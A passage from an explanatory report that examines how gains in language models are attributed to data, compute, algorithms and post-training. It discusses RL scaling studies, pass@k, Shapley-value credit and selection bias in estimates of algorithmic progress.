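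This is a reason to be cautious about the crossing points that Mohri and colleagues found, because they measured them mainly by loss. Unfiltered text may need more compute to outperform filtered text on benchmarks than on loss. Their results on three benchmarks show roughly the same trends but are much noisier.

BETR shows that the same change in training data can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the benchmarks. In models with 7 billion parameters, selecting text to match ten standard benchmarks raised the average score on them from 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline to 66.5. On 39 other benchmarks, it lowered the score from 46.3 to 44.2.

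Patel and Han encountered the same problem when they compared corpora from different years. The Pile, a later corpus that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. They suggest that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scale because it contains more text.

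### How much of "algorithmic progress" is data?

Many estimates of AI progress have one term for compute and count everything else as algorithmic progress. Training compute is approximated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so additional tokens count as compute even if they are repeats. Replacing tokens with better ones leaves C unchanged, so any benefit is counted as algorithmic progress, along with the gains from better architectures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists data as a third driver of progress, alongside compute and algorithms.

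The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress* (2025) that data account for a large part of this remainder. Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mainly to training data that match the tasks people test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Llama 2 might still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. Millidge also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, mostly from AI developers.

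The comparison with Llama 2 is suggestive, but Qwen3's training data were also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality. Millidge proposed a better test: train models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han later ran such an experiment, and their estimate of 12.0× for data against 3.7× for recipes supports Millidge's view. However, they used small models, and their datasets were mostly different selections from Common Crawl. They did not test synthetic data or expert-written material, which are central to Millidge's argument.

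Dividing the total efficiency gain by the known algorithmic gains is a poor alternative way to estimate data's contribution. Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000× for 2012 to 2023. One version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper accounts for 6,930× of it, which seems to leave about 3.2× for data and everything else. Another version accounts for 3,360×, which leaves about 6.5×. But Gundlach and colleagues also mention a criticism by Parker Whitfill that the historical estimate may be about ten times too high, which would make the total 2,200×, less than either version explains. One of the co-authors, replying to readers of Millidge's argument, also said that their method measures loss and does not show how much performance on actual tasks improved because of data.

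Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds Millidge's argument plausible, and thinks improved data are a better explanation than scale-dependent algorithms for recent gains made without much growth in training compute. Ho finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which was needed to produce the distillation data. Ho also notes that some studies find very fast progress even though they try to exclude such models, and is not convinced that the argument can account for it.

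Data probably account for more of the benchmark gains in small models than recipes do, but the evidence does not establish this for frontier models, partly because a new corpus can differ from an old one in both quality and size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^19 FLOP requires about 5.8 billion tokens, less than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, so Patel and Han's experiment barely tested the effect of running out of data. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require about 41 trillion tokens, or more than 4,500 epochs of OpenWebText. The advantage of newer data over OpenWebText would then probably be far greater than 12×, even if careful filtering barely helped at that scale.

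## How post-training gains depend on the base model

Better pretraining data can raise a model's score both by improving the base model and by making post-training more effective. The second effect, an interaction between pretraining and post-training, is easiest to see in reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers, where a program marks each attempt at a problem as right or wrong.

### Why the base model must sometimes succeed

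Most of the experiments below use an RL algorithm called GRPO. The model makes a group of k attempts at each problem. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts more likely if their reward is above the average for that problem, and less likely if it is below. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

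If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that a group contains at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a weak base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a strong one solves it once in 10:

| | Weak base (p = 0.1%) | Strong base (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 with a success | 0.8% | 57% |
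| Groups of 64 with a success | 6.2% | 99.9% |

With groups of 8, the strong base gets something to learn from about 70 times as often. Larger groups don't solve the weak base's problem, because a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to contain a success but also uses eight times as much compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 5 and 64 in a one-billion-parameter model. Both reached similar final accuracy, but the small groups needed much less compute, especially on hard problems.

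A group of attempts is useless for RL if they all succeed or all fail. With groups of 8 attempts, a model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets every attempt right in 92% of groups. The model therefore learns most from problems of intermediate difficulty, and the base model determines which problems those are.

Long tasks magnify small differences between base models. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with T decisions, where the model earns a reward only if every decision is right. If each is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is P^T. With 12 decisions, raising P from 60% to 80% raises that chance from 0.2% to 6.9%. In this analysis, RL makes little progress at first and then speeds up as rewards become more frequent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate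 worked solutions, shortens the slow phase.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats the same idea more generally. It uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a base model assigns to good answers, and presents coverage as necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing the success rate before RL. The task was to produce one particular film quotation, and only an exact match earned a reward. They used four Qwen models in their original form and again after fine-tuning that made the quotation more likely. The table lists the results in order of the starting success rate:

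| Model | Before RL | After RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 0.48% | 10.0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 3.52% | 99.9% | 96.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned | 7.96% | 92.5% | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 14.04% | 98.7% | 84.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 28.75% | 99.6% | 70.9 |
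| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 42.8% | 100.0% | 57.2 |

The gain rises steeply with the starting success rate and then falls, because a model that starts at 43% can gain at most 57 points. Although the original Qwen3-8B was the largest model, it gained nothing because it never produced the quotation.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is right, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a benchmark, researchers average it over all the problems, so pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems:

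| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 76.6% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL raises pass@1 by 32.5 points but lowers pass@16 by 26.6 points. The trained model reliably solves the first problem but no longer produces the rare attempts that solved the second.

Researchers call the effect of RL "sharpening" when it raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) but not its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts (pass@k for large k). In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that RL mostly sharpens, because base models caught up with RL-trained ones when both had enough attempts. Other researchers reported that RL taught models to solve problems that the base model could not.

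Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reproduced both results in one experiment. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. On new problems of this length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the RL training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds new ability only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL training problems are just beyond what the model can do reliably.

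Another experiment tested how much prior exposure RL needs. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about a zoo or a school. When a new kind of story made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When simple examples of that story made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A small change in pretraining data can therefore determine whether RL appears to contribute a lot or nothing.

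### A joint law for pretraining and RL

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how pretraining and post-training combine by varying both. The study used chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. SFT then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, RL trained them on chess puzzles and rewarded them only for finding every move of the solution.

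Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters and carried out 36 RL runs on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). They summarise the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a reference level of 10^20 FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term gives the score at the reference level of RL compute. The factor g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. The two functions have these forms:

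f(L) = a + b · e^(−cL)

g(N, T) = d + m · log₁₀ T + n · log₁₀ N

The fitted values for f are a = 0.031, b = 130 and c = 12.85. Lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 therefore raises the predicted score at the reference level from 14% to 24%.

The number of points a model gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute, g, grows with pretraining, so the effects of pretraining and RL are not additive. Shen and colleagues fitted the formula four times, leaving out a different model size each time, and m came out between 0.016 and 0.019. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds almost 2 points more to a model pretrained on ten times as many tokens. Combining ten times the tokens with a hundredfold increase in RL compute adds 3 to 4 points more than the sum of the two separate gains.

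The coefficient for model size, n, is usually smaller and less certain. It ranged from 0.004 to 0.014 and was highest when the fit left out the largest model. Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining tokens matter more than size for how quickly RL improves a model. Size still affects the result through f, since a larger model has a lower loss.

The formula predicts the level of performance better than the rate of improvement. At the reference level of RL compute, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score (a correlation of 0.99). The correlation between pretraining tokens and the rate of improvement was 0.84. When Shen and colleagues predicted the largest model's results from the other three, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with less than 2 points for each of the smaller models.

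The formula also assumes that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. A full RL curve is S-shaped, with a slow start and a ceiling, so a straight line fits only the middle. On the easiest puzzles, the stronger models soon approached the ceiling, and further RL added little. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for their ceilings to be estimated. These ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss, so extra RL could not fully make up for weak pretraining.

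### How to divide compute between the stages

Shen and colleagues count 10 operations per parameter for each token in RL, compared with 6 in pretraining, because in RL the model has to generate its attempts and a reference copy has to score them. They looked for the split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL that gave the highest pass@1. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The formula gives a best share of about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does.

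With a small compute budget, it is best to use most of it for pretraining, since RL achieves little with a weak base model. As the budget grows, returns from pretraining diminish and RL becomes a better use of compute. But this trend may not always hold. In the model of Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. Developers in that model can use more compute for SFT, which also raises the performance that RL eventually reaches, whereas Shen and colleagues kept the SFT recipe fixed. The model consists of simple linear networks, so we can't use it to predict where the share would start to fall for real language models.

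A stage that takes 28% of the compute at the best split could account for much more or much less than 28% of the gain. At that split, the last unit of compute improves the score equally in both stages, so moving a little from one to the other would not help. But this doesn't determine how much either stage contributed in total.

RL also gets more credit relative to pretraining when performance is measured by pass@1 than by pass@16. In the chess models, RL consistently improved pass@1. In the larger ones, it barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it, while more pretraining often raised it.

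The probabilities that the models assigned to individual moves help explain this. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. As a result, some puzzles became solvable, while others became harder to solve even with many attempts.

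Chess has exact rules and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, so Shen and colleagues do not expect the same coefficients in language models. But they found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, which they saved at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining. Later versions scored higher after RL and improved faster. Since the model's size was fixed and its loss fell as it saw more tokens, this test can't separate the effects of loss, tokens and size.

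### Larger models or more relevant data

In the chess experiments, every extra token was relevant to the puzzles. Bansal and colleagues tested relevance and size separately. They pretrained a language model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematical, and applied RL without SFT to versions saved during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. RL failed with some random seeds on versions this early, but the failures stopped at about 10 billion tokens.

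On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL helped less, so Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the base model. One was to increase its size to 4 billion parameters while keeping the same 50 billion tokens. This raised scores both before and after RL, but the gain from RL was hardly any larger. The other was to keep the original size and add 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning, which made the gain from RL much larger.

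Two details limit what this comparison can show. The larger model was pretrained on only 12.5 tokens per parameter, compared with 50 for the original and about 20 in Chinchilla's recipe, so it may have been undertrained. The added data also included over a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of closely matched data than for the value of data in general.

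A study of larger models did find that size makes RL more effective. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They modelled the error rate, ε, on 500 other problems:

ln ε = −k(N) · ln C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

C is RL compute, E(N) sets each model's starting level, and k(N) measures how efficiently a model of size N learns. As N grows, k(N) approaches the limit K_max. One of their fits for the base models gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, which implies these results:

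| Parameters | k(N) | Errors removed by ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 27% |

Larger models learn more efficiently, but the advantage levels off. The exact limit is uncertain because Tan and colleagues tested only one size above 32 billion parameters. The comparison also depends on the unit. According to a second formula that they fitted to the early part of each run, RL could lower the error rate by at most 18.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 32.8 for the 32-billion one and 30.8 for the 72-billion one, so the largest model had slightly less to gain in points than the next largest.

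Base models of similar size can also differ in how much they gain from RL. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3 models, and the same formula fitted well with different constants. For instruction-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters, ten times the RL compute removes roughly 16% of the Llama model's errors and 21% of the Qwen model's. The RL settings were the same, so the gap comes from the starting models.

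The RL gains were also mostly in mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions hardly changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Starting from a larger base model did not make RL on mathematics more useful for these other tasks.

Tan and colleagues' formula implies that k(N) should roughly triple between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, but Bansal and colleagues found that the gain hardly increased. The different units explain some of this discrepancy, since an equal gain in points is a larger relative error reduction for a model that starts with fewer errors. The 4-billion-parameter model was also undertrained, which could explain more of it. Neither study trained a full grid of model sizes and data, so the effect of size on RL gains remains unsettled.

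The evidence for relevant data is stronger because the chess models, the synthetic word problems and the MATH experiment all agree. A stronger base gains more from post-training when it can sometimes solve problems that a weaker base almost never solves. Once the base already solves most of those problems, the gain in points has to shrink.

### What a before-and-after comparison measures

Developers often compare a base model with its post-trained version and present the difference as the contribution of post-training. The difference is a marginal contribution on that particular base. Clay and colleagues' second experiment illustrates how much it can change. They took a single problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve it. In one version of the experiment, they first strengthened the model by fine-tuning it on the correct solution. They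 also tried two kinds of reward, one for a correct final answer only and one with partial credit for correct intermediate steps. The table gives the success rate over 128 attempts:

| | Before RL | RL, final answer only | RL, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Strengthened model | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

When only the final answer is rewarded, RL adds 59.3 points to the strengthened model but only 6.3 to the original. The 53-point difference depends on both changes. RL's share of the 82-point joint gain is 8% if it is credited first and 72% if it is credited last. The order still matters when gains are measured in log-odds, where RL's share is 20% if credited first and 56% if credited last.

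With partial credit, the pattern reverses, and RL adds more to the original model (88.3 points) than to the strengthened one (60.1 points), which ends with a slightly lower score. Partial credit lets a model learn from partly successful attempts, so it no longer has to find a complete solution by chance. The need for a base model that already succeeds therefore comes from all-or-nothing rewards and does not apply to all RL.

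This is an extreme case, with one problem and a reward designed around its known solution. It also suggests that no fixed starting success rate is enough to ensure that RL works. RL produced little improvement on the AIME problem from a starting rate of 3.9%, but near-perfect results with the film quotation from 3.5%.

Within post-training, the credit for one stage can depend on another in the same way. For later versions of Bansal and colleagues' base model, RL alone gave about the same pass@1 on GSM8K as SFT followed by RL. SFT would therefore get some credit if it were counted first, but almost none if it were counted after RL. RL raised the pass@32 score when applied directly to the base model, but slightly lowered it when applied after SFT. A developer who measured each stage in the standard order would conclude that SFT broadens what a model can solve and RL narrows it, even though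 RL also broadened it when applied directly to the same base model.

The gain measured by comparing a model before and after RL can include improvement that does not depend on the reward. Clay and colleagues trained models on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics benchmarks, whereas a version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. They suggest that random rewards reinforce the answers a model already gives most often, which helps if those answers are usually right. A control run with random rewards can therefore show how much of a gain comes from the base model's existing tendencies.

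The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 has the same limits. If the two models share a base, the difference between their scores is a fair estimate of what reasoning training added to that base. The gain would probably be smaller on a weaker base, because there would be more training problems that the model never solved. It could be larger or smaller on a stronger base, depending on how much room for improvement remained.

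Testing several post-training methods on each of several base models would measure this dependence directly, but the experiment's designers would have to decide what counts as the same post-training. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose RL problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within several, and to update the selection as the model improves. Following this advice for two base models would mean training them on different problems, so their post-training would no longer be the same. Giving both models the same problems would put one at a disadvantage.

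## Shapley values and averaging over every order of credit

Post-training's share of a gain depends on whether it is credited before or after the base model. Researchers who want a single figure usually work out the share in every possible order and take the average. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members.

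### The formula and its axioms

With n causes there are n! possible orders, so three causes have 6 and four have 24. The Shapley value of cause i is

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(B and i) − v(B)]

The sum runs over all the orders, and B is the set of causes that come before i in each one, so every term is a marginal contribution of i. With three causes, i's contribution to the old model has a weight of 1/3, its contributions to a model with one of the other two causes have weights of 1/6 each, and its contribution to a model with both has a weight of 1/3.

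For scale (S) and post-training (P), the formula reduces to

φ_P = ½[v(P) − v(0)] + ½[v(SP) − v(S)] = v(P) − v(0) + I/2

Each cause gets the gain it gives alone plus half of the interaction, I.

The argument for an equal split comes from a proof that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the whole gain that satisfies three axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call these symmetry, dummy and additivity in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Symmetry requires equal credit for two causes that make the same difference to every combination. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for a cause that never makes a difference. Additivity requires each cause's credit for the sum of two scores to equal the sum of its credits for the two scores.

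The symmetry and dummy axioms are hard to object to, but without additivity they would allow many other divisions of credit. Kumar and colleagues study the use of Shapley values to explain which inputs drove a model's prediction, and they argue that adding two such problems together has little meaning in that setting. Addition has a clear meaning for benchmarks, because many published scores are averages of several tests. But averaging in points gives a different result from averaging in log-odds, so the axiom has to be applied in one chosen unit.

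### The running example

For the three tests in the running example, post-training gets these amounts of credit, in points and as a share of the gain:

| | Hard test | Original test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training first | 1.1 (10%) | 15.0 (24%) | 15.0 (60%) |
| Post-training last | 7.2 (64%) | 23.1 (38%) | 2.9 (12%) |
| Shapley value | 4.2 (37%) | 19.0 (31%) | 9.0 (36%) |

Post-training's share of the score gain ranges from 10% to 64% when credit is assigned in a single order, but the average over all orders stays close to a third, which is its share of the gain in ability. This match is partly luck. The average would be exactly a third on every test if the curve from ability to score were a parabola, and an S-curve is not very different from a parabola over a modest distance.

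The stability disappears with a sharper curve, such as when a model passes a task only if its ability is above some threshold. The four models have abilities of −2 (old), −1 (new post-training), 0 (new scale) and 1 (both). If the threshold is 0.75, only the model with both improvements passes, and post-training's Shapley share is 50%. At −0.5, new scale is enough by itself but new post-training is not, so post-training's share is 0%. At −1.25, either improvement is enough by itself, and the share is 50% again.

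The 50% at the highest threshold illustrates the same problem as Lewontin's bricklaying example. There is no wall without both mortar and bricks, so the Shapley value gives each man half the credit, however hard either worked.

Even when the average is stable, it doesn't correspond to any particular change to a model. On the original test, for example, no two of the four models differ by 19.0 points.

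### Image classification

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used Shapley values to divide progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Earlier researchers had chosen an accuracy level and measured how much less compute newer networks needed to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the result depends heavily on the level chosen. By this method, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but every 0.7 months for 88%, since an old network might never reach 88% on any realistic budget.

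They instead fitted a formula to data on about a hundred networks:

accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = 0.89 + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · ln(compute)

D = 1.78 + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · ln(data)

Compute and data are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, used. The year stands in for the quality of algorithms. To compare two networks, Erdil and Besiroglu changed the year, compute and data from the old network's values to the new one's in each of the six possible orders, then averaged the predicted gain from each change.

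Algorithms got between 25% and 71% of the credit, depending on the pair of networks. The share was highest for the step from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, which both used the same amount of data, and lowest for the step from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds, no share for algorithms changed by more than 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the shares hardly depend on the unit for this formula and these networks, most of which fall on a part of the accuracy curve that bends gently.

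### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues applied the same method to language models. They collected about 400 models from some 200 papers, and 231 of the models had all the necessary information. They measured performance as perplexity, e^L, where L is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The test texts were Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection.

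Their formula adds yearly efficiency terms to the scaling law:

L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Better algorithms have the same effect as giving each model more parameters (at a rate of a/α per year) or more data (b/β per year). Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss, E, because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

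Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates sum to the yearly growth in efficiency. The published estimates, a = −0.001, α = 0.083, b = 0.038 and β = 0.030, give a rate of about 1.25, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/1.25 years, or between six and seven months. Ho and colleagues also tried other versions of the formula and settled on a halving time of about eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. An earlier version of the paper gave a narrower range, from 5 to 14 months, even though it was a 95% interval.

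They then used the preferred formula to calculate Shapley values for pairs of well-known models. The table shows some of the published shares, with the algorithms' share from the earlier version by Ho and colleagues in the last column:

| Pair | Parameters | Amount of data | Algorithms | Algorithms, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
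| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48% | 20% | 33% | 25% |

Algorithms get about 41–44% of the credit for the first step and 5% for the step to GPT-2. Ho and colleagues summarise the range as 5–40% and offer these values only as illustrations.

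Part of the difference comes from the dates. The first pair is four years apart and the third only one, and the formula estimates algorithmic progress from a model's date, regardless of the methods it uses. The step from the LSTM to the transformer therefore gets credit for only two average years of progress, even though it is the most famous change of architecture in the field.

In a separate analysis, Ho and colleagues let the transformer have its own effect on loss. They estimated that it gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. On a log scale, this is about 23% of the period's algorithmic gains.

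### Two answers from one study

The same paper also divides progress without Shapley values. If the halving time is extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times as much compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. The log share of algorithms is

ln 22,000 / (ln 22,000 + ln 1,000,000) = 10.0/23.8 = 42%

This is higher than nearly all the Shapley shares in the table. Ho and colleagues themselves summarize the contribution of algorithms as roughly half that of compute, which would make it about a third of the total.

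The gap between 42% and 5% comes mostly from the unit of measurement. In a log share, a tenfold gain in data efficiency counts the same as a tenfold increase in parameters, since both multiply effective compute by ten. Their effects on loss differ greatly in the fitted formula, because the exponent for parameters (0.083) is nearly three times the exponent for data (0.030). Almost all the estimated algorithmic progress is in data efficiency, which has the weaker effect.

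Take the smallest model and dataset in the study, and multiply both the parameters and the data efficiency by 100. According to the published constants for the WikiText-103 test, perplexity changes like this:

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old size | 107 | 80 |
| 100 times the parameters | 49 | 37 |

The two changes contribute equally to effective compute, so the log share of algorithms is 50%. But algorithms account for 38% of the fall in perplexity if credited first and 17% if credited last, and their Shapley share is 27%.

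Now suppose the hundredfold algorithmic gain made parameters, rather than data, more efficient. The two changes would then have identical effects in the formula, and the Shapley share of algorithms would be 50%. Effective compute would grow by the same amount in both cases.

This matters because researchers can't reliably distinguish the two cases from the data. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the study's first author, later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data efficiency to parameter efficiency. The overall gain was much more stable. The Shapley shares therefore depend on the least certain part of the fit.

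The 42% is also uncertain. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and those endpoints would make the log share of algorithms 73% and 20%. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, between two models in their data, and scale-dependent improvements may explain part of such a large figure. When they compared models that matched the performance of two older systems, the halving times were 11.7 and 16.6 months. At those slower rates over all nine years, the log share would be 32% or 25%.

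Some of the gains that the formula attributes to algorithmic progress may also come from a change in how researchers tested their models. Newer models can take more preceding text into account, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

### Shares of a difference and shares of a variance

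The more recent *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much the shares can depend on the quantity being divided. The study analysed 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to predict each model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer.

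The Shapley values divide R², the fraction of the variation among models that the regression explains. Compute, release date and developer are correlated, so how much each explains depends on the order in which they enter the regression. On average over all the orders, compute explains 32% of the variation among all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers.

The same regression gives compute far more credit for the difference between two frontier models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by about 2.5. Greater compute contributed +2.9, progress shared by all developers +0.7, the change of developer +0.3, and effects specific to the two models −1.3. Compute's share of this gain is about 116%, and there is no order to average over because the regression assumes that the effects add in log-odds. The figure of 80–90% in the study's abstract refers to the level of performance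 at the frontier, not the difference between two models.

These results are consistent because compute differed about 5,000-fold between the two frontier models, whereas many of the 809 models differ little in compute and a lot in other ways. Lewontin's objection to the analysis of variance applies to the 32%, since that figure describes a particular collection of models. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but compute remained the main source of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues excluded models with such estimates.

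### Selection bias in the fitted trend

All these results assume that the fitted formula separates compute from algorithms correctly. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that the formula used by Ho and colleagues may not. That formula treats all models published in the same year as having equally good algorithms, but some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

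Whitfill shows the effect with a simplified formula that has only the data term:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here ε is the amount by which a developer's algorithms are better or worse than the average for that year. Nobody observes it, so the regression leaves it out. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes to data some of the gains that came from algorithms. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, b/β, is too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, both errors are reversed. Whitfill proves this under mild assumptions.

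Either pattern is plausible. A company with good engineers may be good at both designing algorithms and collecting data. But a company with much better algorithms might already be ahead of its competitors and see no reason to pay for a larger training run.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the study's actual dataset sizes and years, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much algorithms vary among developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

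The estimated rate of progress may be too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the regression by Ho and colleagues gave only about 0.04. Using the experimental value would make the estimated rate about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think they differ because most of the models in their data fall in a range of compute where it is hard to tell different exponents apart.

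The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, so it reduces the total by far more than ninefold. Over nine years, a rate nine times slower would turn 22,000× into 22,000^(1/9), or about 3×, and the log share of algorithms would fall from 42% to 7%. Dividing the total by ten, as in Gundlach and colleagues' account of the criticism, would leave a log share of 36%.

A total of 3× is hard to believe, because replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer gave a gain of up to 29× even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models. The bias could be less than ninefold and still be large.

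Anson Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because other estimation methods also show rapid progress. This reasonably supports the general conclusion, though many of those estimates also rely on observational data and could share the same bias. It doesn't support the Shapley shares, because averaging over the orders can't correct a formula that gives the wrong score for each combination. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which something unrelated to algorithms changed how much compute developers used.

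### Combinations that nobody trained

Calculating a Shapley value requires a score for every combination of old and new causes. When comparing the 2012 recurrent network with Gopher, one combination is a model with Gopher's size and data but 2012 algorithms. Nobody trained such a model, so its score comes from the formula.

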